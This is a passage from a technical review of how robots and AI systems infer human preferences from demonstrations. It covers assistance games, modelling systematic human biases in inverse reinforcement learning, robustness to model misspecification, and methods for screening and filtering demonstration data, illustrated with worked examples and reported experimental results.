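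Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, and the robot gives that shape a probability of b. The person puts a block at the side. Anyone who wanted this shape would do so, but someone who wanted the other shape would also do so half the time. For a literal learner, the probability rises to

b / (b + 0.5 × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

and it can't go any higher, even if the robot assumes that people never make mistakes. If b is 0.2, it rises only to 1/3. Whenever b starts below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot still bets on the wrong shape and puts its block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the wrong shape and puts its own at the side. Nothing the person does can get them the shape they want.

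Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling and prove that it applies whenever the best action for the true goal is also best for another goal. The grass example follows the same formula, and one walk on the pavement raises the probability that the grass is off limits from 1/2 to 2/3. The ceiling limits what a single action can reveal, but each further walk doubles the odds again. A literal learner with several recordings can therefore get past it, while a robot that has to act after one move can't.

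A pragmatic robot avoids the ceiling by modeling how a person would act with a literal robot that sometimes errs. Someone who wants both blocks at the side should place the first one there, because the robot might then place the second there too. Someone who wants one block on top and one at the side should place the top one first, because the robot will then very probably add the other at the side. If people reliably follow this reasoning, their first move reveals the goal with certainty.

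The scores below follow from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's payoffs, which add 1 point for each correct block and subtract 1 for each wrong one. The average assumes that 20% of people want both blocks at the side and that the robot knows this.

| Person | Robot | Both at the side | One at the side, one on top | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
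| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, and in this example the pragmatic robot does better if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac don't dispute the ranking, but they argue that, however accurate its model of people is, a pragmatic robot responds more to what they do and so gives them more control over the outcome. The table supports this, since people can get either shape from a pragmatic robot by making the right first move, whereas a literal robot never builds the less common one.

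The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Milli and Dragan care about how well things go given what people actually do, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac care about what people could achieve. Someone who doesn't know the convention can still make the wrong first move and get the wrong shape. In repeated live interaction, they might notice the mistake and learn from it, but someone who hands over a recording can't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so nobody knows how quickly people would learn the convention.

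Their proof that one round of this reasoning is enough applies to what they call action-separable games. In these games, for each goal, a person who is teaching has at least one action they wouldn't choose for any other goal. Using that action must still let the two players do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The software can check both conditions quickly, but a game can meet them only if the person has at least as many actions as there are goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclips-and-staples game doesn't qualify, because the person has only three options to convey a value that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

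The signal can also be weak. Suppose b is 0.2 and the imagined literal robot has β = 1, so it errs often. Someone who wants both blocks at the side then gains 0.92 points on average by starting there instead of on top. If the imagined robot has β = 10, it almost always builds the other shape wherever the person starts, and the gain shrinks to 0.003 points. For a person with β = 5, a block at the side would raise the pragmatic robot's belief from 0.2 to 0.71 if the imagined robot has β = 1, but would barely change it if the imagined robot has β = 10. The designer can set the imagined robot's β to 1, but this helps only if people think of the robot in the same way.

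### Solving larger games

Working out the best pair of strategies for a person and a robot takes a lot of computation. The original method considers every possible rule linking what the person wants to what they do next. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives the example of a cooking game where the person can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two recipes there are 4² = 16 rules, but with ten there are more than a million. The paper's method avoids listing them. Because the person knows the recipe, the method can calculate their best action for each recipe directly from the robot's plan. It also works for people who follow the Boltzmann model instead of choosing perfectly. In its solutions, the person sometimes makes a worse move as a signal, and the robot interprets it correctly.

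Such games still had only around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. The system trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next actions, then uses these predictions to search for helpful moves. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. The best assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built 7%.

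Laidlaw and colleagues then tested an improved version with 16 people, who each built the same house alone and with three assistants. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant could infer the right height and remove the other excess blocks. The researchers had assigned the house, so these results don't show that the system can learn people's own preferences.

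The choice of simulated player strongly affected how helpful the assistants were. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight players. Two simply tried to maximise reward, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann model. Assistants trained with these two players did worst. After five minutes, the Boltzmann-like player had completed 96% of a house, compared with 42% for real people. The best assistants were trained with players that combined planning with imitation of recordings of five people. Players based on imitation alone predicted individual actions slightly better but led to less helpful assistants, which fits Milli and Dragan's warning about judging a model by its predictions. This evidence favours learning from data how people behave, including when they have a helper. It doesn't favour either the literal or the pragmatic assumption.

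Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, don't assume that the assistant starts out knowing what a person's actions mean. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see, and takes an action. The assistant responds, and both see the resulting reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players that guarantee that, over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

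Halving the remaining shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about 4 times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing new strategies. The assistant can use many standard learning algorithms, but the person has to follow a prescribed one that rarely changes strategy, so that the assistant has time to adapt. Ordinary users don't follow an algorithm, and a robot that learns from recordings doesn't see a reward after each action. For now, the guarantee fits two cooperating programs better than it fits a person demonstrating a task.

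## Systematic errors and biases in demonstrations

The walker who goes round the garden may have no objection to crossing it and may just not know there is a path through. If so, they will go round every time, and after three walks a learner that assumes β = 1 and started with even odds will assign a 99.8% probability to an objection the walker doesn't have.

Random slips do less harm than systematic errors. With β = 1, someone who knows the path and doesn't mind using it still goes round by mistake on about 12% of walks. Each detour raises the learner's odds that the person minds using the path, and each crossing lowers them by the same factor. Crossings are about seven times as common, so more data corrects the learner. When the error is systematic, every walk moves the odds in the same direction, so more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. A learner that assumes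 the walker is less reliable still reaches that conclusion, but more slowly. With β = 0.25, it is 82% sure after three walks that the person minds using the path, and 99.8% sure after twelve.

It helps if the learner's hypotheses include the right explanation. Suppose it initially assigns a 20% chance to the walker not knowing the path. After three walks round, its confidence in the cost is only 79%. After twenty, that falls to 57%, because someone who knew the path would probably have crossed by mistake at least once by then.

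### Where systematic errors come from

Not knowing about the path is a false belief. People also misjudge probabilities and their own abilities. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes too late. A learner that attributes the delay to random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. A learner that thinks the student overvalues immediate pleasures might conclude that they enjoy writing through the night, and delete the draft so they can write it again.

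Limited planning can mislead a learner even when the person's beliefs are all correct. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead takes a small reward nearby without considering a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person compared the two will conclude that the small one is nearly as good.

People can also plan well and then abandon the plan. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 some of them take the $100. Economists call this time inconsistency. Habit can have a similar effect. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

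Physical limits matter most when people guide a robot by hand. Someone with a stiff shoulder may carry the cup low because reaching higher hurts, and the recording will look like a preference for carrying it low.

### Walking past the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues' main example is about temptation. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she gets near the shop, she goes in and eats there instead. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

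Both women discount rewards hyperbolically, which means that a reward's present value is

reward / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how impatient the person is. Value falls steeply over the first few steps of delay and slowly after that. Suppose k is 1, the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café is worth 18.

| Where Alice is | Present value of the doughnuts | Present value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 6 steps from the shop and 8 from the café | 10/7 = 1.43 | 18/9 = 2.00 |
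| 1 step from the shop and 3 from the café | 10/2 = 5.00 | 18/4 = 4.50 |

Alice prefers the café when she sets off but the doughnuts when she reaches the shop that sells them. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee the change. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the short route will end in doughnuts, which are worth 1.43 to her now. The 10-step detour to the café is worth more, at 18/11 = 1.64, so she takes it.

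Given k, the value of the doughnuts and the fact that Alice is naive, a learner can reverse this reasoning and infer from her path that the café is worth between 12.9 and 20. If it were worth less, she would have set out for the doughnuts, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past them. Beth's detour gives a range of 15.7 to 20. A learner that uses only the Boltzmann model can't infer either range. It infers that Alice likes doughnuts best because she ate them, and treats anything odd about her route as noise.

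Evans and colleagues' algorithm estimates a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience, reliability and naivety together from their behaviour. In one test, the same person ate doughnuts on two outings and took the detour to the café on a third. The algorithm estimated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café, while a version that didn't model time inconsistency gave the doughnuts a higher probability. Of 50 people shown the same three outings, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion could be evenly split.

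People's explanations depended on what they knew about the walker. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation, whether the walker gave in to it or avoided it. Another 71 participants saw a single trip without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Some thought the walker who took the detour was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The algorithm also ranked these explanations among the most likely. The experiments show that the algorithm reasons much as people do, but not whether either gets real preferences right, because the walkers were drawings on a map and had no real preferences to check against.

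### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a preference

The algorithm chose among a few kinds of bias that the researchers had picked in advance. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer without such a list.

1. Behaviour is the product of a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns a person's wishes into actions, so it includes all their skills and biases.
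2. Observation can reveal the person's policy at most. Armstrong and Mindermann grant the learner perfect knowledge of it, so that it can predict what the person would do in every situation.
3. Any reward function fits any policy if it comes with the right planner. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour observed.
4. Opposite pairs fit equally well. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward function. The walker who avoids the garden may want to protect the flowers and plan well, or want to trample them and plan as badly as possible.
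5. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Reversing both parts takes only a few extra symbols, so the opposite pairs are about equally simple. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be, such as a planner that ignores a reward of zero, or a person who gets one point for doing whatever they happen to do.
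6. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated. It has to specify, for example, how much irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

If all this is right, a learner that favours simple explanations will favour absurd ones over the true one. More demonstrations can't help, because the learner already knows the whole policy. Varied environments, which settle other kinds of ambiguity, can't help either, because a strange enough planner can account for behaviour in all of them.

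Some steps are more secure than others. The third and fourth follow almost immediately from the definitions. The fifth requires a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The sixth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions, so any particular explanation contains choices the behaviour doesn't determine. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple rule without success.

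An AI system may still be able to learn preferences from demonstrations, but it also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. These have to come from outside the demonstrations. People must share some of them, since they judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. The Boltzmann model is itself a strong normative assumption.

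Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help an observer infer their preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that she will lose. She calls in both cases, but an observer who knew whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which she wanted. With a real person, the observer would first have to work out what the processes in their brain represent.

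### Learning the bias

Shah and colleagues tested how well a system can learn preferences under weaker assumptions. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so that many tasks can reveal a shared bias. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who wanted the opposite and always chose the worst plan for getting it would also behave consistently. They therefore also assume either that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person plans close to optimally.

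If the rewards for some tasks are known, a neural network first learns from those tasks how the person chooses actions given the rewards. The software then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks. If no rewards are known, the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, and the software then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

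The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids. One was optimal, and the others were naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each also had a version that made random mistakes. The learner received 8,000 demonstrated policies and, in the version with known rewards, knew the reward for 7,000 of them. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by acting on the rewards the learner inferred, averaged over each group of six demonstrators.

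| Planner the learner used | Without random mistakes | With random mistakes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

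Learning the planner gave the best averages, but the results depended heavily on the starting point. When the software trained the network and the rewards together without first teaching the network to plan well, the agent earned 3% of the maximum, about what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

In the first column, where the demonstrators had a bias but made no random mistakes, learning the bias was no better than assuming that they were optimal, and an exact calculation based on that assumption beat both. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator usually still reached the best square, which was all the learner needed to know. They conclude that the errors introduced by using a neural network as a planner outweigh the benefit of learning the bias. Learning the bias had the clearest advantage when demonstrators were both easily tempted and error-prone.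 For the naive demonstrator in this group, using known rewards raised the score from 77% under the Boltzmann assumption to 98.5%.

An alternative is to give less weight to data that look biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to estimate how likely each human judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowers β for the suspicious ones. The training data were comparisons between two answers rather than demonstrations, and by default three quarters of them favoured the biased answer. The trained models chose biased answers less often than models trained with a fixed β. This can work because the remaining quarter favoured the unbiased answer. If all the data share the same error, as with the walker who doesn't know the path, the learner has no better data to rely on when their weight is reduced.

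A learner that can intervene has another option. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) studies users who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results, while an observer sees only their choices. Suppose two cafés satisfy a customer on 80% and 40% of visits, but the customer fails to notice a quarter of the good visits. This customer will choose exactly as an unbiased customer would if the rates were 60% and 30%. An observer can't tell the two customers apart however long it watches, even though both are otherwise ordinary.

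Confirmation bias is easier to detect. If the observer arranges a run of bad visits to a café the customer already trusts, an unbiased customer eventually stops going, but one who discounts bad news keeps coming back. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run can distinguish the two with any desired reliability, if the customer was confident enough beforehand. The test doesn't work on the customer who misses a quarter of the good visits, because that bias has no effect on bad ones. It also requires giving someone bad experiences, which few designers would want to do outside a practice task.

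### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

A biased person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one if the learner has an accurate model of the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events, and gave the learner the exact kind and strength. The learner used recordings of 30 actions in small random environments. For seven of the eight kinds, it inferred the reward better than from a rational person at one or more strengths. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

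Rational people with different preferences often act the same way, which makes it harder to infer their preferences from their behavior. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned far enough ahead merged between two other cars no matter how much they wanted to go fast. Drivers who planned only a few steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but tried to overtake by leaving the road if they cared more. With four possible reward functions, recordings of drivers with the shortest planning horizon gave the learner about half the information it could have gained, while recordings of those with the longest horizon gave it almost none.

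Chan and colleagues found that when the learner wrongly assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. In Shah and colleagues' results, the same assumption still earned 80% of the maximum reward, but Chan and colleagues measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the garden, a learner that ignores the walks gives the truth a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. After three walks by someone who doesn't know the path, it gives the truth about 0.25%, for a loss of 6.0. A learner can be that wrong about the reward and still act well if the error doesn't affect which action is best.

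An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. In many cases, learners that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength did much better than those that assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator. So did learners that confused two forms of short-sightedness, such as ignoring everything beyond a certain point and discounting the future too steeply.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to give deliberately short-sighted demonstrations. People should do this only if the learner's software is designed for it, because any other learner would mistake the short-sighted choices for preferences.

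### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise condition for a learner with unlimited data. They count two reward functions as equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order or, under a looser standard, if both have the same best policies. A model that recovers a reward function equivalent to the person's when it describes them correctly will still do so when it describes them wrongly only if they behave exactly as it predicts for some equivalent reward function.

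A wrong β can pass this test if the learner is free to rescale all the rewards it infers, because the error then changes only their scale. In the garden, the learner can't do this because the penalty for each minute of walking is fixed at 1. If the true penalty for crossing is 4 and β is 0.25, the walker goes round on 62% of walks, and a learner that assumes β = 1 infers a penalty of only 2.5. It would then cross to avoid a detour of 3 extra minutes, even though the walker would prefer the detour.

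A yes-or-no standard doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far the inferred reward function is from the true one. Their measure first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as scale and potential-based shaping. If they simply subtracted one function from the other, doubling every reward would count as a large error although it changes no decision, and two tiny reward functions with opposite signs would count as close. The resulting distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the rankings are identical. A model is ε-robust to a kind of misspecification if this distance never exceeds ε, whatever the true reward function is.

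They conclude that, by this standard, very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This can happen with the discount factor, one of the parameters they consider. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.90 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger one 50 steps later. The later reward must be worth 194 to them, but a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will infer that it is worth 13.

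These are worst-case guarantees. If the learner can rule out most reward functions in advance, it may do much better, and Skalse and Abate's definitions allow for such prior knowledge. Their results don't establish how often real demonstrators would cause errors of this size.

Villin and colleagues reach a more reassuring result in an appendix to their paper on choosing environments. They consider a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective, or whose β isn't quite what the learner assumes. Up to constant factors, they prove that

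learner's policy loss ≤ an error that shrinks with more demonstrations + the demonstrator's own policy loss

Both losses are measured against the true objective, and the demonstrator's loss is taken from the environment where it is largest. A demonstrator whose mistake loses little reward therefore adds little to the learner's loss, but more demonstrations can't remove this extra loss. If only the value of β is wrong, the bound on the extra loss grows with the square of the relative error in β. A 10% error adds at most a hundredth of some constant, and a 50% error adds at most a quarter of it.

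The two results are compatible because Villin and colleagues assume that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. This fits a person who slightly misunderstands the goal and consistently pursues the wrong version. It doesn't fit the walker, who would start crossing the garden if somebody put up a sign, or Alice, who reaches the café whenever there is no doughnut shop on the way. No single reward function explains what either does in both situations, so the bound doesn't cover false beliefs about the environment or temptations that come and go.

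### What a protocol can do

Some of these errors can be prevented before anyone records a demonstration. The briefing can include a map, and the walker can try both routes in a few practice walks, like the practice rounds in the coloured-tile experiment.

A briefing is less likely to help with temptation, because Alice already knows where the doughnuts are. Asking her to choose her whole route before she leaves would record her preference at the start, when she values the café more than the doughnuts. Treating that as her real preference is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Evans and colleagues also make such an assumption when they treat what she would choose without discounting as her true preference. Protocol designers should choose their assumption deliberately and write it down.

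The protocol should also record what each demonstrator knew or believed about which routes existed, what was open and how likely a spill was. If the record shows that the walker didn't know about the path, the learner can leave the probability of a penalty at its initial 50%. Without the record, the same three walks raise it to 99.8%. People can't report every bias this way, but they can usually say whether they knew about a path.

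Tasks with a known reward can reveal errors that people don't report. Suppose the researchers first pay the walker enough to get home as fast as possible that the money outweighs any concern for the flowers, and the walker still goes round three times. If the learner started with a 20% probability that the walker didn't know the path, that probability is now 99%. If the walker then goes round three more times without payment, the probability that the walker cares about the flowers stays at about 50%.

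The learner needs so few walks because it has only one alternative explanation to consider. Shah and colleagues' network, which started with no list of possible biases, learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, far more than any person could demonstrate. A short list of likely biases is therefore more practical, and Chan and colleagues' results suggest the list needn't describe them exactly. However, both teams used simulated demonstrators whose biases stayed the same from task to task. A person paid to hurry may look for a shortcut they would never notice on an ordinary walk home, so the paid tasks should resemble the real ones as closely as possible.

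## Selecting demonstrators and filtering what they provide

When many people demonstrate a task, the system also has to handle the differences between them. Some are more skilled than others, and they may do the task in different ways or want different things. A designer can often throw out a clumsy recording without losing much, but throwing out recordings from people with unusual wishes changes whose preferences the system learns.

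### Skilled and unskilled operators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much demonstrators' skill matters. Six people steered simulated robot arms remotely, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of each task. Two were experienced, two adequate and two beginners. One experienced operator also recorded 200 demonstrations. Researchers call the dataset robomimic and still use it to test methods for filtering demonstrations.

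The table shows how often robots succeeded at one of the harder tasks, putting a square nut on a rod. The right-hand column is for a version of behaviour cloning that also takes recent situations into account.

| Training data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the two experienced people | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 from the two adequate people | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 from the two beginners | 22.0% | 39.3% |
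| 200 from the experienced people and the beginners | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 300 from all six | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 200 from one experienced person | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding the beginners' recordings to the experienced people's made plain cloning worse but helped the version with memory, so whether a poor demonstration hurts depends on the learning method. With both methods, 200 demonstrations from one expert worked better than 300 from six people. Mandlekar and colleagues think this is probably because the larger set contains worse demonstrations and a wider mix of styles.

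### Why averaging two good paths can fail

Mixing styles can produce a bad policy even if every demonstrator is skilled. Suppose a laptop 30 cm wide stands in the middle of a table. Half the demonstrators carry a cup past it on the left, 30 cm from its centre, and half pass it on the right at the same distance. A common way to train a policy is to minimise the average squared error of its predictions. A policy that always goes left has an error of 0 for half the demonstrations and 60² = 3,600 for the rest, so its average error is 1,800. A policy that goes straight ahead has an error of 30² = 900 every time. Training therefore favours the path over the middle of the laptop, which nobody took. If 70% of people go left, the path with the lowest average error is 12 cm left of centre, which is still above the laptop.

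This happened with a real robot in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022). The robot had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original operator always tilted the pan forward, but a later participant tilted it sideways. After training on both people's demonstrations, the robot moved the pan sideways and forward at once and failed.

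One remedy is a policy that can represent several distinct options and pick one. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced such a policy with one that predicts a single action, success rates after training on data from all six people fell substantially, including a relative drop of 58% on a two-arm task. But this remedy isn't always enough when people add a few demonstrations in a new style to an existing set. In one of Gandhi and colleagues' simulated tasks, the success rate of a network that could represent two styles fell from 8.0% to 4.7% after they added recordings from the least compatible operator.

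### Screening for compatible demonstrations

Gandhi and colleagues' own remedy is to check each new demonstration against a policy trained on the first operator's recordings. The policy consists of five networks. If the five disagree about what to do in a situation, the situation is new to them and any action is welcome. If they agree, the software scores the new action as

compatibility = 1 − (squared difference from the predicted action) / λ

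with a minimum of 0, where λ sets how much difference to tolerate. With λ = 0.4, a squared difference of 0.1 gives a score of 0.75, and anything from 0.4 upwards gives 0.

The software can use this score to delete incompatible actions after a demonstration or to guide people during one. In the guided version, participants first watched five examples of the original style. A light then showed green or red as they worked. The software rejected a demonstration if more than 5% of its actions scored 0, and showed the person the three worst stretches next to a comparable example.

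| Task | First operator only | With unguided newcomers | With guided newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut on a peg (simulated) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Egg on a plate (real robot) | 60% | 30% | 85% |

Guiding demonstrators worked better than deleting incompatible actions from the unguided recordings, which raised success only to 9.7% for the nut and 22.0% for the hammer. The large gain with the egg comes from four people who all demonstrated without guidance first, so practice may explain part of it. The nut task is a fairer comparison because 16 people were randomly assigned to the two conditions, and it showed a much smaller gain.

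The method treats the first operator's way of doing things as correct. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong when people have real preferences, such as whether to pour the milk or the cereal first. If the first operator pours the cereal first, the red light steers everyone else towards doing the same.

### One reward function or several

A learner that infers a reward function has less trouble with the laptop, because "stay clear of the laptop" explains both the left and the right path. It has more trouble when people want different things. Suppose ten people walk home past the garden, where going round takes 2 extra minutes. Six don't mind crossing it, and four would walk up to 8 extra minutes to spare the flowers. With β = 1, the six go round on 12% of walks and the four on almost all, so the group goes round on 47% of walks.

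A learner that fits a single reward function to these walks infers a penalty of 1.9 minutes for crossing, which describes none of the ten. Since this is less than the 2 minutes that crossing saves, a robot acting on it would cross. But the average penalty across the group is 3.2 minutes, so going round would suit the group better overall. The fitted penalty is too low because someone who cares strongly can't do more than go round every time, so a strong preference looks much like a moderate one in the data.

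Learning a separate reward function for each group avoids this. Given that 40% of people mind crossing, and how much they mind, the learner can assign an 85% probability that a particular person minds after they walk round once, and 98% after they do so twice. The learner needs several recordings from each person, labelled by who made them. With one anonymous walk each, it couldn't distinguish these ten people from ten who all had a penalty of 1.9 minutes. A robot that works for one person at a time can use that person's reward function. If it works for all ten at once, somebody still has to decide how to weigh their wishes against each other.

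### Filtering by the policy's own errors

Coaching and careful labelling are possible only while people are still recording. A developer who already has thousands of demonstrations can only choose among them. Some filters pick demonstrations that resemble the target task. Others estimate how each demonstration would affect the policy, usually by training on it or by running the policy, which takes longer.

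*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PICKER, which estimates this effect without training. The developer starts with a general-purpose policy, a few demonstrations of the new task (the targets) and a large pool of other demonstrations (the candidates).

1. Run the policy on the situations in the targets and subtract the action it predicts from the action the person took. These errors show what the policy still has to learn.
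2. Calculate the errors for every candidate in the same way.
3. Compare moments from each candidate with moments from the targets. "Affinity" measures how similarly the policy represents the two situations. "Agreement" is the cosine of the angle between the two errors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
4. Multiply affinity by agreement, average the result over the 64 best-matching target moments and then over the whole demonstration, and keep the candidates with the highest scores.

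The method works because training on a moment shifts the policy's predictions in the direction that corrects its error at that moment, mainly in situations that the policy represents similarly. In one example, a moment with an affinity of 0.54 and an agreement of 0.64 scored 0.34, and one training step on it reduced the policy's error measure on the other target demonstrations by 17.6%. Another moment came from a situation more like the target, with an affinity of 0.72, but its agreement was −0.32, and training on it increased the error measure by 12.1%.

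Jeong and colleagues tested PICKER on three robomimic tasks, selecting 45 demonstrations for each.

| Selection | From "better" operators | From "okay" operators | From "worse" operators | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | 33% | 38% | 40.9% |
| STRAP, which picks by visual similarity | 63% | 24% | 13% | 57.3% |
| PICKER without agreement | 59% | 26% | 16% | 52.9% |
| PICKER | 76% | 14% | 10% | 58.2% |

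PICKER identified the skilled operators' demonstrations without using the labels. However, the labels rate operators rather than individual recordings, so a beginner's best attempt is still labeled "worse". PICKER's lead over STRAP in success rate is also too small to mean much. On a larger benchmark with 4,500 candidates, PICKER reached a success rate of 35.3%, compared with 30.9% for random selection and 30.4% for using all the candidates. Choosing the demonstrations took about 2 minutes per task, while the methods that train on the candidates took 13 to 505 minutes.

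Simpler filters use only the movement. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) break the path of the robot's hand into frequencies and discard the recordings with the most total power, which they intend as a measure of jerkiness. When they discarded half the robomimic recordings of the square-nut task, the rest had an average operator grade of 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.99 for random selection and 2.67 for perfect selection. They report that filtering also improved a robot's success at opening a microwave, which it learned from demonstrations by five older adults at a retirement facility.

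Their formula may not measure jerkiness, though. It adds up the power at all frequencies, and by Parseval's theorem that total depends only on the hand's positions and the length of the recording. Shuffling the moments of a smooth path into a random order would leave it unchanged. The filter may work largely because beginners take longer, as they did in Mandlekar and colleagues' data. If so, it would also discard recordings from someone who prefers coffee to be carried slowly.

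### Defects that filters miss

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, June 2026) tested seven filters on simulated demonstrations of moving an object to a goal. Bedi damaged 40% of the demonstrations in known ways, hid the damage labels from the filters and trained a policy on what each filter kept. Some demonstrations had subtle defects, such as a tremor or an early ending, while others had a serious error in which the gripper opened on the way and dropped the object.

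A filter that checks for unusual patterns in the actions ranked a sound demonstration above one with a subtle defect 97% of the time. Using it raised success from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% achieved with perfect filtering. The same filter did hardly better than chance on demonstrations with dropped objects.

| Filter, when objects were dropped | Uses | Ranks sound above defective | Success |
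|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filtering | Hidden labels | 100% | 62.7% |
| Distance to the most similar demonstrations | Path and actions | 86% | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the typical path | Path | 76% | 37.3% |
| No filter | – | – | 36.0% |
| Unusual action patterns | Actions | 54% | 35.3% |
| Smoothness | Actions | 24% | 27.3% |

None of the filters that use only actions clearly helped. The smoothness filter usually ranked the demonstrations that dropped the object above the good ones. It also appeared to harm the policy, but with only three training runs per filter, that could be due to chance. Bedi chose a defect that shows up in the path and not in the action statistics, so the experiment's design partly explains why the action-only filters failed. The results for the two filters that use the path are more informative, because they show that detecting a defect doesn't guarantee a better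 policy. Both detected most of the bad demonstrations, but one recovered 12 of the 27 percentage points lost and the other about 1.

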